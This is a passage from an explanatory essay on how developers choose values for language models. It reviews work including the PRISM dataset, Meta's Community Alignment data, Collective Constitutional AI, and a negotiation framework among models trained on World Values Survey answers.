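A common compromise is to treat rights as a limit and let opinion guide the model within it. The Universal Declaration gives men and women equal rights in marriage and when it ends, which should rule out a model answer that only husbands may seek a divorce. But it doesn't address whether divorce is morally justifiable, which is the question WVS respondents answer. The boundary of the limit is also disputed. Zhou and colleagues' two human assessors disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a personal preference.

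Wu and Bodhwani recommend keeping the description of opinion separate from the decision about how to act on it. Johnson similarly argues that an evaluation should reveal whose values a model expresses without prescribing whose it ought to express. Doing so doesn't resolve the dispute, but it stops a developer from presenting a contestable moral choice as a measurement. A developer who reports matching a national survey still has to argue that matching it was right.

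### Asking people how a model should behave

A person who thinks divorce is never justifiable may still want a chatbot to explain divorce law without comment. The WVS scale doesn't measure that preference, so some researchers ask people about the models directly.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The researchers asked them to spend some of the conversations on their own values or on something controversial in their community. Participants also wrote instructions for how an AI should behave and rated how much various qualities matter in a model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Reflecting the participant's values averaged only 54, with answers spread widely above and below that. Many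 participants evidently care little whether a model reflects their values, which is what a national alignment target is meant to achieve.

PRISM doesn't represent world opinion. Its participants all spoke English and worked on an online platform, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Only the British and American samples match census figures, and only on a few basic characteristics. Participants' stated preferences also correlated only weakly with how they explained their choices in actual conversations, so neither source is reliable alone.

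Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger than the YouGov survey from the same project but covers fewer countries. It contains 233,319 choices between model replies by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the choices are in languages other than English. The annotators explained their reasons for 44% of the choices. At least ten people judged the same set of replies for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see directly how much people disagree.

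The project's most useful lesson is that people's choices can't reveal a preference for religious replies if none of the replies on offer is religious. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model for four replies that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Surveys have a similar limit, since respondents can only choose from the listed answers, but the survey team writes those answers, whereas here the model under study writes the replies.

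Meta's researchers trained models towards each end of the cultural map as an experiment, but state that they don't advocate releasing a model optimised solely for any one of these values. They present the dataset as a way to learn what different people prefer. This rules out optimising for a single value but leaves the company to choose among the other possible targets.

Public input on a model's rules comes closest to a democratic decision. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, and then trained a model on the result. This measures what people think a model should do, which values surveys don't measure. However, the participants all came from one country and voted without debating the proposals. Full deliberation would measure considered opinion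 instead of first reactions, because people would also hear objections and could change their minds. Sorensen and colleagues describe a related project at Google DeepMind, in which a model learned to write consensus statements that people preferred to any single person's statement. But a statement that most people can accept may leave out what a minority cares about most.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, used language models in place of the public. They trained eight models on WVS answers, each for a different country, including Iraq, Denmark, China and the United States, and had them negotiate in pairs. Each model earned points for keeping to its original principles, for proposing things the other side could accept and for not repeating itself. Negotiation ended when neither side could gain by changing its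 position. In debates without these rules, the agreements drifted towards the values of English-speaking countries.

Such a system could help a developer find possible compromises to put to real people. It can't give a rule democratic legitimacy, because no Iraqi or Dane took part in the negotiation. The negotiation instead used survey answers from their countries, processed by a model that may have lost some of the variation in them.
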